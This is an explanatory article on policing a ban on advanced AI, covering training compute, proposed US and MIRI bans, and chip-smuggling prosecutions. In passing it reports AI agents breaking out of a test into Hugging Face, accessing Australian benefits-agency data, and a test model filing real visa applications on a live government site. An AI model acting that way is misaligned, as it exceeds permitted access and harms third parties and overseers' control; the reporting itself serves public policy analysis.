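# Policing a ban on advanced AI: how states could pursue the developers and carriers of prohibited systems

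## What would it mean to police a ban on AI, and does anyone do it now?

A ban on AI, as its advocates use the phrase, is a law against building, running or possessing certain kinds of AI system, usually the most capable ones. Unlike ordinary regulation, a ban has no conditions that a company can meet in order to go ahead. To police a ban, a state would have to assign officials to find the people who break it, stop them and bring them to court.

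No state appears to have a police force that pursues the makers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No legislature appears to have passed a ban for such a force to enforce, though drafts exist, such as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Several states do police related activities. American agents pursue people who smuggle restricted AI chips, and the United Kingdom has made it an offence to possess certain image-generating models. Whether this work could grow into policing a general ban depends a good deal on what there is for investigators to find, and therefore on how a model is made.

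### What an agency could look for

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In training, the developer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the wanted output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, but there is far too much of it for ordinary processors, so developers link thousands of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which each perform many multiplications at once. When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file. Running the finished model on new input, which is called inference, does not change that file.

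A rule of thumb gives the size of the job: about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Meta published the relevant figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of 2024 that is well behind today's frontier but makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

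Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the model. If each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second, training takes the whole cluster about ten weeks. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw some 11 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of nine thousand American homes. At two bytes per weight, the trained model is a file of about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under two hours. With the weights compressed to one byte each, a single server holding eight H100s can run the model, so training used up to two thousand times as many chips as running one copy does.

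An agency could target people, chips, facilities or files. The people are the developers who train or modify a model, the operators who run it, and the carriers who move or store weights or chips. Few people can lead a frontier training run, and most of them work openly for companies with addresses and payrolls. Their skills take years to acquire, so they spread slowly. But an agency can't confiscate skills, and a researcher barred from this work in one country can move to another.

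Advanced chips are hard to duplicate because a handful of firms make them, in factories that cost billions of dollars to build. Somebody also has to sell, ship and install each chip, which leaves invoices and customs declarations for investigators to follow. But a single chip is small enough to carry by hand and cannot be identified from a distance.

The facility is the easiest target to spot. A site with tens of thousands of chips needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and a large building, and an owner who loses one cannot replace it quickly. But only training and large-scale service need a site that large. One copy can run on an eight-chip server, which fits in any commercial server room and looks like the other servers there.

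Files are the hardest case for an investigator. A weights file can't be recognized by sight, an identical copy costs almost nothing to make, and police who seize one copy learn little about how many others exist.

So an agency's job gets much harder once training ends. Until then it can look for large, slow and expensive things, but afterwards there may be only a file and a server to find. Modification is even harder to police, because adapting existing weights for a new purpose can take a tiny fraction of the original computation. Once a capable model circulates freely, many more people could break a ban on development. An agency that wanted to rely on big, visible targets would have to act before training ends.

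### Regulators and police

Regulators do nearly all AI enforcement today. They set duties for firms they already know, receive reports, inspect and issue fines, and they have leverage because those firms want to stay in business. A police-style agency may begin with a suspected offence and no identified suspect. It needs the power to search premises without the owner's consent, seize equipment and refer suspects for prosecution, and its evidence has to meet the standards of a criminal court.

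The European Commission is a good example of a regulator. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a provider (the Act's term for a firm that puts a model on the market), evaluate the model through an interface or its source code, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are serious powers against a company with European customers. But Commission officials cannot arrest anyone, and a fine based on turnover means little to a secret group that has none.

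Regulators also depend heavily on what firms tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation. It adds that California's officials thought the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI is a famous company and had an interest in looking cooperative, but a developer breaching a ban would have good reason to report nothing.

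The idea of an AI police force appeared first in fiction. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the Turing police, officers of the Turing Registry, monitor artificial intelligences to keep them within permitted limits. They arrest the hacker Case for conspiring to augment one, and the AI then kills the officers by taking over nearby machines. A real agency would probably also have to pursue the humans who help an AI, since a court can try a person.

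### The American position

The United States has no licensing regulator or police force for frontier AI. President Donald Trump's administration has explicitly opposed creating such a regulator, and the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The arrangements the federal government has built since September rely on promises from companies and existing laws.

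On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised to set up four layers of checks: technical controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and the agreement is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company picks its own auditor, because the text provides for no common government-appointed auditor. It also sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted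 in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. For now, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, fairly summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows. The Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, is a task force on AI in general. Advocates of a ban use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

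Trump set it up as a committee, not a police force. He had earlier spoken of modelling it on the Space Force, a branch of the military, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former federal prosecutor, chairs it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the consumer-protection and competition agency), a defence undersecretary and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump's announcement did not indicate what authority it has, and El Cronista found nothing in the published material giving it a role in enforcing the accord.

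The committee adopted its charter on 15 October. This gave it 120 days to do its work, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027. Members must review the risks of AI and how companies report breaches and hacks, and recommend how the government could respond better "under existing authorities". Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes this phrase from press accounts of the charter. Members may also propose legally requiring developers to report. No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. A committee on law enforcement and responsibility was created there under the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, but Clayton said that any action against wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force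 sets path for study and reviews*.

Two days after that meeting, Clayton made the remark that comes closest to a claim of police powers. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in a television interview reported by MeriTalk (2026). He was referring to a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again.

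The case shows how far the comparison with a constable holds. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Officials replied with an instruction, and the incident-handling practices that three federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary. The Force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but announced no penalty. Clayton added in the same interview that he did not want to hold developers back. If the Force recommends compulsory reporting and Congress agrees, the United States would move closer to the European arrangement, but it would still have nobody whose job is to look for developers who don't report incidents.

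On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, and this one does include people who can arrest and prosecute, from the FBI, the Criminal Division and the National Security Division. In a memorandum dated 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche assigned the group to organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, resolve overlaps between them, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. The targets, as quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, are foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and others "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct" who misuse the technology. The list does not include training a very powerful model, which is not in itself a crime because no ban is in force.

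The group's origins point the same way. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it absorbed the staff and open matters of an earlier task force, which the Justice Department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, as CBS News reported in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Prosecutors must notify the new task force, when it asks, before they bring charges in AI matters. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations, but Blanche's memorandum provides that it should not, and lets prosecutors skip the step in an emergency. There is no record yet to show how it will work in practice. Still, if Congress passed a ban, the group would have investigators and prosecutors close at hand, unlike the Super Intelligence Force.

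### Proposals that come nearer to a ban

Some governments are considering stronger measures. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom of California released expert recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Setting that cap at zero would ban one kind of AI development. The further self-improvement goes, the fewer skilled people a forbidden project needs, which could leave an agency with fewer people to pursue. The recommendations are not law, and a shutdown order works best on a company that has already given the state its name and shutdown procedure.

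Australia is considering a new criminal offence for AI developers. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data held by Services Australia, the government's benefits agency, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in mid-September. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and promised an AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian. One recommendation is that the Attorney-General's Department, the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs consider an offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer would commit it if its model did damage that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Ministers have agreed only to consider this. Even if they legislate, the offence would require harm, so it would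 not cover someone who secretly trained a prohibited model that caused none.

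## What would a ban forbid, and which agency would enforce it?

The offence that Australia is considering requires a victim. A ban has to apply before anyone is harmed, so its drafters must decide what counts as wrongdoing by a developer. Two drafts are detailed enough to compare. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, describes the forbidden system mostly by what it could do. The other is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines most of its limits in numbers of chips and arithmetic operations.

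### The bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has little chance of becoming law soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If Congress has not passed the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends, it lapses and the sponsors have to reintroduce it. A British counterpart, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, has similar prospects. Bills from individual members very rarely become law in the UK, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains.

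The American bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system would qualify if it exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government.

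This ban would be permanent. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill also adds a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. From then on, companies could develop or sell such systems only with a charter from the department. Meta already exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold in 2024, when it used nearly four times as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B.

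The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have it monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their existence and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Monitoring is familiar work for a regulator. Removal is harder because it depends on being able to take an ability such as hacking out of a finished model and show that it is gone. Developers can train a model to refuse requests, but when Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, users could still get round these refusals fairly easily. The department would have nothing to destroy until someone had broken the ban, and it would then have to find every copy of the weights.

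The summary mentions no agents with the power to search buildings or arrest people, so the department looks more like a licensing regulator than a police force. Criminal cases would presumably go to the FBI and the Justice Department, as with other federal crimes.

### The penalties

People who break the ban or the pause, or try to get round them, could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors say this is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Section 832 of title 18 of the US Code, for example, sets a 20-year maximum for taking part in, or knowingly supporting, the nuclear-weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power".

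But the statute on building a bomb oneself, section 2272 of title 42, is much harsher. A person who unlawfully develops, makes or possesses an atomic weapon faces 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. The maximum sentence for building a superintelligence would thus be five years shorter than the minimum for building a bomb, which seems inconsistent with Sanders's statement that AI is "an existential threat to humanity".

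Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. American law has something similar for banks, which can lose their charters after a conviction for money laundering. For a large AI company, this would be a far more serious threat than a fine. But dissolving a company would not delete its models, and its chips would go to someone else unless the government seized them.

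### Do existing models already qualify?

The sponsors' wording has changed. Their 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, their press release had dropped "match" and raised "a broad range" to "most domains". On the day of the announcement, Sanders described something more remote, a mind "smarter than any human" and beyond human control (quoted in Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). His office's press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, whereas the summary called for the new agency to remove that ability.

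The summary of 3 September would have banned both superintelligence and AI that matches humans across all cognitive domains, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The later wording drops "match", so it appears to allow a system that equals people without surpassing them, if one can be built that stays at that level.

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to the bill's test of exceeding human performance across most domains. If Brockman was using that definition and was right, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had already released a banned system.

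OpenAI's lawyers would have many ways to dispute whether a model outperforms humans in "most domains", because the sponsors' summaries do not specify which humans to compare it with or how to count domains. Today's best models write computer code and answer examination questions better than most adults, but they compare less well with the leading specialist in each field. AI wins most domains if mathematics, law and programming are counted separately and everything that needs a body or months of work is counted as one domain, but dividing the list differently could give the opposite result.

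The department could settle what the ban covers by publishing a list of tests and a passing score. Until it did, a strict reading of the ban would require officials to start by destroying products already on sale, while a lenient reading might cover no existing system.

### Banning an outcome or banning a step towards it

The other half of the definition, that a model could disempower humanity, would be harder to prove in court. The only conclusive proof would be the model doing it, and by then it would be too late to prosecute. Prosecutors would have to rely on test results, expert opinion and extrapolation from weaker models. The defence would call its own experts, and a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

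Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system. They gave this up because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. Under such a rule, developers might not find out whether a project was a crime until they had finished it.

One reply is that the law uses fuzzy terms all the time. Juries decide whether a driver was reckless or a doctor negligent. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court held that the crime of restraining trade was not too vague to prosecute, although it reversed the convictions because of errors in the jury instructions. Justice Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on correctly guessing where a jury will draw such a line. The law also punishes attempts before anyone is hurt, and the bill covers them. Several AI companies have openly named superintelligence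 as their goal, so a prosecutor could start with their announcements.

This reply is partly right, but it works best against companies that talk openly about their goal. They would stop talking about it once it became a crime, and a secret project would never have disclosed it. Courts also learned what counts as reckless driving from thousands of actual cases, but they would have no earlier superintelligence to use for comparison.

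The alternative is to ban a precursor, a measurable step that comes before the harm, as nuclear law already does. Section 2272, the statute with the 25-year minimum, also punishes unauthorised dealing in plutonium and enriched uranium, so prosecutors can bring charges before anyone builds a bomb. Investigators can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. For AI, the nearest equivalents are chips, buildings and the number of operations in a training run.

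Sanders had earlier proposed a blunt precursor ban. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In their statement announcing it, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Officials could police much of such a rule by looking at building sites, but it would not affect chips already running, and their owners could go on training larger models.

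The superintelligence bill contains a better precursor rule in its pause, since an investigator would only have to show that a developer had passed 10²⁵ operations. After the pause, the charter requirement could serve the same purpose. A prosecutor would have to prove the size of the training run and the absence of a charter, but not that the system threatened humanity. For this to work, the criminal penalties would have to cover building without a charter, but the sponsors' summary attaches them only to "the pauses and prohibitions".

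### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues also define superintelligence by outcome, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition matters far less under their draft because authorities don't have to test the model. They must assume that anyone who trains above the draft's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

An American criminal court would probably not accept that assumption as it stands. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume a defendant's intent. Congress could avoid the problem by making over-limit training an offence regardless of the developer's intent.

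The draft limits computation in three ways. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the bill's figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and may use only techniques on an official list, and American and Chinese inspectors must sign off on them in person. The draft also prohibits training existing models further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues included this rule because companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. They accept that no one can stop people using those models, but think states could prevent large modifications.

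The ban also requires any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. In 2025 sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, as would smaller sets in different buildings if their owners connected them to work on the same job.

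Some arithmetic shows how these limits fit together. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time for a training run is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

For 16 chips and 10²⁴ FLOP this gives about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years.

| Size of training run | Rule it triggers | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours |
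| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on all training | 5 years | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Sanders–Casar bill: pause, later a charter | 50 years | 9 to 10 months |

Scher and colleagues assume the chips run about two and a half times as fast, because they expect training to use shorter, eight-bit numbers and to keep the chips busy half the time. By their figures, 16 chips would perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Under either estimate, a group that stays within the chip limit would need years to train a prohibited model from scratch, and its equipment would be out of date before it finished.

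With 1,000 chips, worth roughly $31 million at the same price, the job takes a month. So an agency would have to find such a group while it was still buying and installing equipment, or very soon afterwards. The draft leaves open whether authorities could reliably locate sites of that size.

The limit on existing models looks weaker. A group with 16 chips could further train published weights past the 10²³ limit in about six months, or about ten weeks at the speed MIRI assumes. The draft allows that many chips outside monitored sites, so counting chips would not reveal the offence, though informants or evidence from the model itself might. The draft also leaves much ordinary use unrestricted. Anyone could own two eight-chip servers and run existing models on them without telling the authorities.

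The paper calls its numbers guesses that need further study. Its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Arms-control treaties have also set limits below what states already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. Negotiators have also chosen limits based partly on what inspectors could detect. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. The limit of 16 chips is a similar compromise, since a lower limit would be safer in theory but even harder to enforce.

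### Who would enforce the draft

Under the draft, each state that joined would have to create or empower a domestic agency to deal only with research. Its staff would keep in touch with people working near forbidden subjects and tell them what is prohibited. They would also impose penalties heavy enough to deter violations and run a secure channel for researchers to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

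Restricted research includes methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and work on better AI chips. Under the draft, inspectors would also interview researchers and track their employment. Medical, industrial and other specialised AI stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

Ordinary law enforcement and intelligence services would search for the chips. States would have 120 days to find every set of chips above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and hand over a register of locations and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, although some small owners might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

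The American department would license companies and monitor their models, while the MIRI agency would monitor researchers. Both would need another force to search premises and arrest suspects, and neither scheme's sponsors have described that force in any detail.

An international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would check on the states. It would receive the registers, coordinate inspections and maintain the list of approved training techniques. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its only members at first, each holding a veto. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the agreement of both, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly offsets this by having each country run its own intelligence effort against cheating. States could also take stronger action against a persistent violator.

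### How better algorithms wear the limits down

A fixed limit on FLOP allows more capable systems over time, because researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data that let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation required falls by two-thirds each year.

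At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today would take 5.3 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. After three years, 16 chips could finish the table's five-year run in 67 days. A lawful run of 10²⁴ operations would by then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, well above the line at which the Sanders–Casar bill treats a system as advanced.

The authorities could lower the limits to keep up. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the Coalition Technical Body lower them immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to agree. But if progress continued at threefold a year, holding capability constant for three years would mean cutting the unmonitored allowance from 16 chips to less than one, so even a single H100 would have to be monitored. Ordinary home computers would eventually matter too, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could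 monitor those and think it morally undesirable to try.

How soon this happens depends on the rate, and estimates vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimated that the required computation halves every 5 to 14 months, or falls between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. After three years, the five-year run would take ten months at the slow end of that range and 12 days at the fast end.

Later work has widened the range in both directions. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested individual improvements and found that most of the measured gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The largest was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied, which is reassuring for an agency worried about someone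 with a dozen chips.

Aaron Scher, first author on the MIRI draft, published a much more alarming estimate a month later. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models released between 2023 and 2025 and also counted improvements made after the main training run. It estimated that the computation needed to match a capability level others had already reached fell roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Scher described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. At 16-fold, a five-year job would take under four months if it started a year later.

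The catch-up rate is probably more relevant to policing, because a secret group can copy published methods. Catch-up may be fast partly because small models can be trained on the output of large ones. A ban on new large models would slow that down, but the old models and their output would still exist.

All these figures come from years when thousands of people were free to work on the problem. The draft bans much of their research because, without such a ban, its limits on chips would soon stop working. Even with the ban, a single discovery could greatly weaken those limits. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An agency would also have no way to track new ideas that compares with counting chips.

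Delay also risks making the draft's limits inadequate. The draft concentrates on training on the grounds that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. It adds that this approach would no longer be enough if a model could do a substantial part of AI research itself. States would then also have to control how people use finished models, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. Sanders and Casar now claim that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, a treaty with only the draft's current limits would come too late to achieve the draft's aim.

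### Would a ban be worth having?

Some opponents object to a ban however well it is enforced. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long opposed precautionary restrictions on new technology. Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), published by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, describes the alarm about generative AI as part of a familiar cycle, in which fears about a new technology run ahead of the evidence and fade as people get used to it. It concludes that lawmakers should not rush. Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that a ban would give up real medical and economic benefits to avoid a harm that nobody has demonstrated.

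Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They write that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, and that their own plan would sacrifice useful AI and risk authoritarian abuse. But they argue that superintelligence would give nobody a chance to learn from the first mistake. They cite surveys in which many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that no government accepts anything like that risk from a nuclear plant. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree and have endorsed the American bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at DeepMind, called "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the present course, the Los Angeles Times reported.

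Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the danger is. Either scheme will seem far too expensive to a reader who thinks the danger remote, but easy to justify to one who accepts the 10 per cent figure. Neither estimate rests on experience, because no such system has ever existed.

The objection about foreign competition is more concrete, and supporters of a ban largely accept its premise. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want a treaty led by the United States and China. The Sanders–Casar bill would take effect at home first and make it US policy to seek international agreements. In the meantime, it would rely on measures such as chip export controls, which American agents already enforce.

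## How are people who smuggle restricted AI chips caught?

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US government to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covers re-exports, so a firm in Malaysia that buys American chips and sends them on to China without a licence also breaks American law. The American agents who pursue chip smugglers do the closest existing work to enforcing a ban on advanced AI.

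### Investigators, charges and sentences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, grants licences and fines companies, as an ordinary regulator does. It also has a small police force, the Office of Export Enforcement, whose special agents can search premises under a warrant, seize goods and make arrests. Neither draft ban provides its new agency with such a force.

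BIS agents usually work their cases with other agencies. Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement that handles cross-border crime, often takes part, as does the FBI, whose Counterintelligence Division looks for foreign governments behind the buyers. Prosecutors from the local US Attorney's office and specialists from the Justice Department's National Security Division take the case to court.

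Prosecutors mainly charge chip smugglers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Sanders and Casar propose the same maximum prison term for building a superintelligence. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, with a maximum of 10 years, and money laundering, with a maximum of 20. To convict under the 2018 act, they must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning that he or she knew the conduct was unlawful. A wrong address on a form is not enough, so court papers in these cases focus on fake labels and private messages.

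Sentences can be far shorter than the maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, as Clough reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). Few chip smugglers have been sentenced yet, so it is too early to say whether this sentence is typical.

Established companies mostly pay penalties instead. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The largest part was a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, twice the value of the chip-making equipment it had shipped to China through a Korean subsidiary. Even a penalty on that scale matters little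 to a shell company set up for a few shipments.

### Operation Gatekeeper

One such shell company was Hao Global, owned by Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman. In October 2024 he bought 60 circuit boards, each made to hold up to eight Nvidia H100 chips, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American customer, though the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the shipment in North Carolina and drove it to New York, and from there it was flown to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The Wire China, which reconstructed the scheme from court papers, found that this first shipment met little resistance.

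The money also came from abroad. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics firm, wired Hao Global $1.5 million for the next order on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 more boards, worth $55.6 million and carrying 2,400 chips in total. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the customer.

In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped Hsu from exporting the first part of that order, 32 boards, enough for 256 chips. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to court documents quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Public accounts don't explain why the agents picked it out.

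After the Atlanta seizure, the smugglers began sending chips through a group of warehouses around New York. According to prosecutors, a technology businessman named Fanyue Gong had workers there cover Nvidia's labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist, and gave instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members. The relabelled chips went to Canada as "adapters", and probably from there to China. Investigators found five instances of shipments going to these warehouses for relabelling.

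In early May somebody told BIS about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. On 12 May an undercover agent watched workers there changing the labels, and the next day agents took away equipment worth more than $30 million, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. They did this so quietly that the smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips.

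On 20 May a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips, if a team could inspect them first. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, organised the team. It arrived at a BIS-controlled warehouse on 27 May and compared the SANDKYAN boards with photographs of Nvidia ones while agents watched on camera. An associate then wired the ransom to an account that the government also controlled. When the smugglers came back the next day with three large lorries, BIS agents intervened and kept the chips.

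Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 and admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department also said it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December. Both have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, so the allegations about the relabelling and the ransom remain unproven against them.

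The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that Hsu would be sentenced on 18 February 2026. He faced up to 10 years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice what the scheme had earned. There seems to be no clear public report of the outcome.

The operation succeeded because a misdescribed shipment and a tip led BIS to goods it could seize. Bank records helped explain the scheme afterwards. More than $50 million had reached a company that US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said had "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). A supplier or bank that looked closely might have asked how such a company could place a $55.6 million order. Lenovo, which nobody has accused of taking part, said this was a standard domestic sale and that the buyer had falsified his identity and paperwork.

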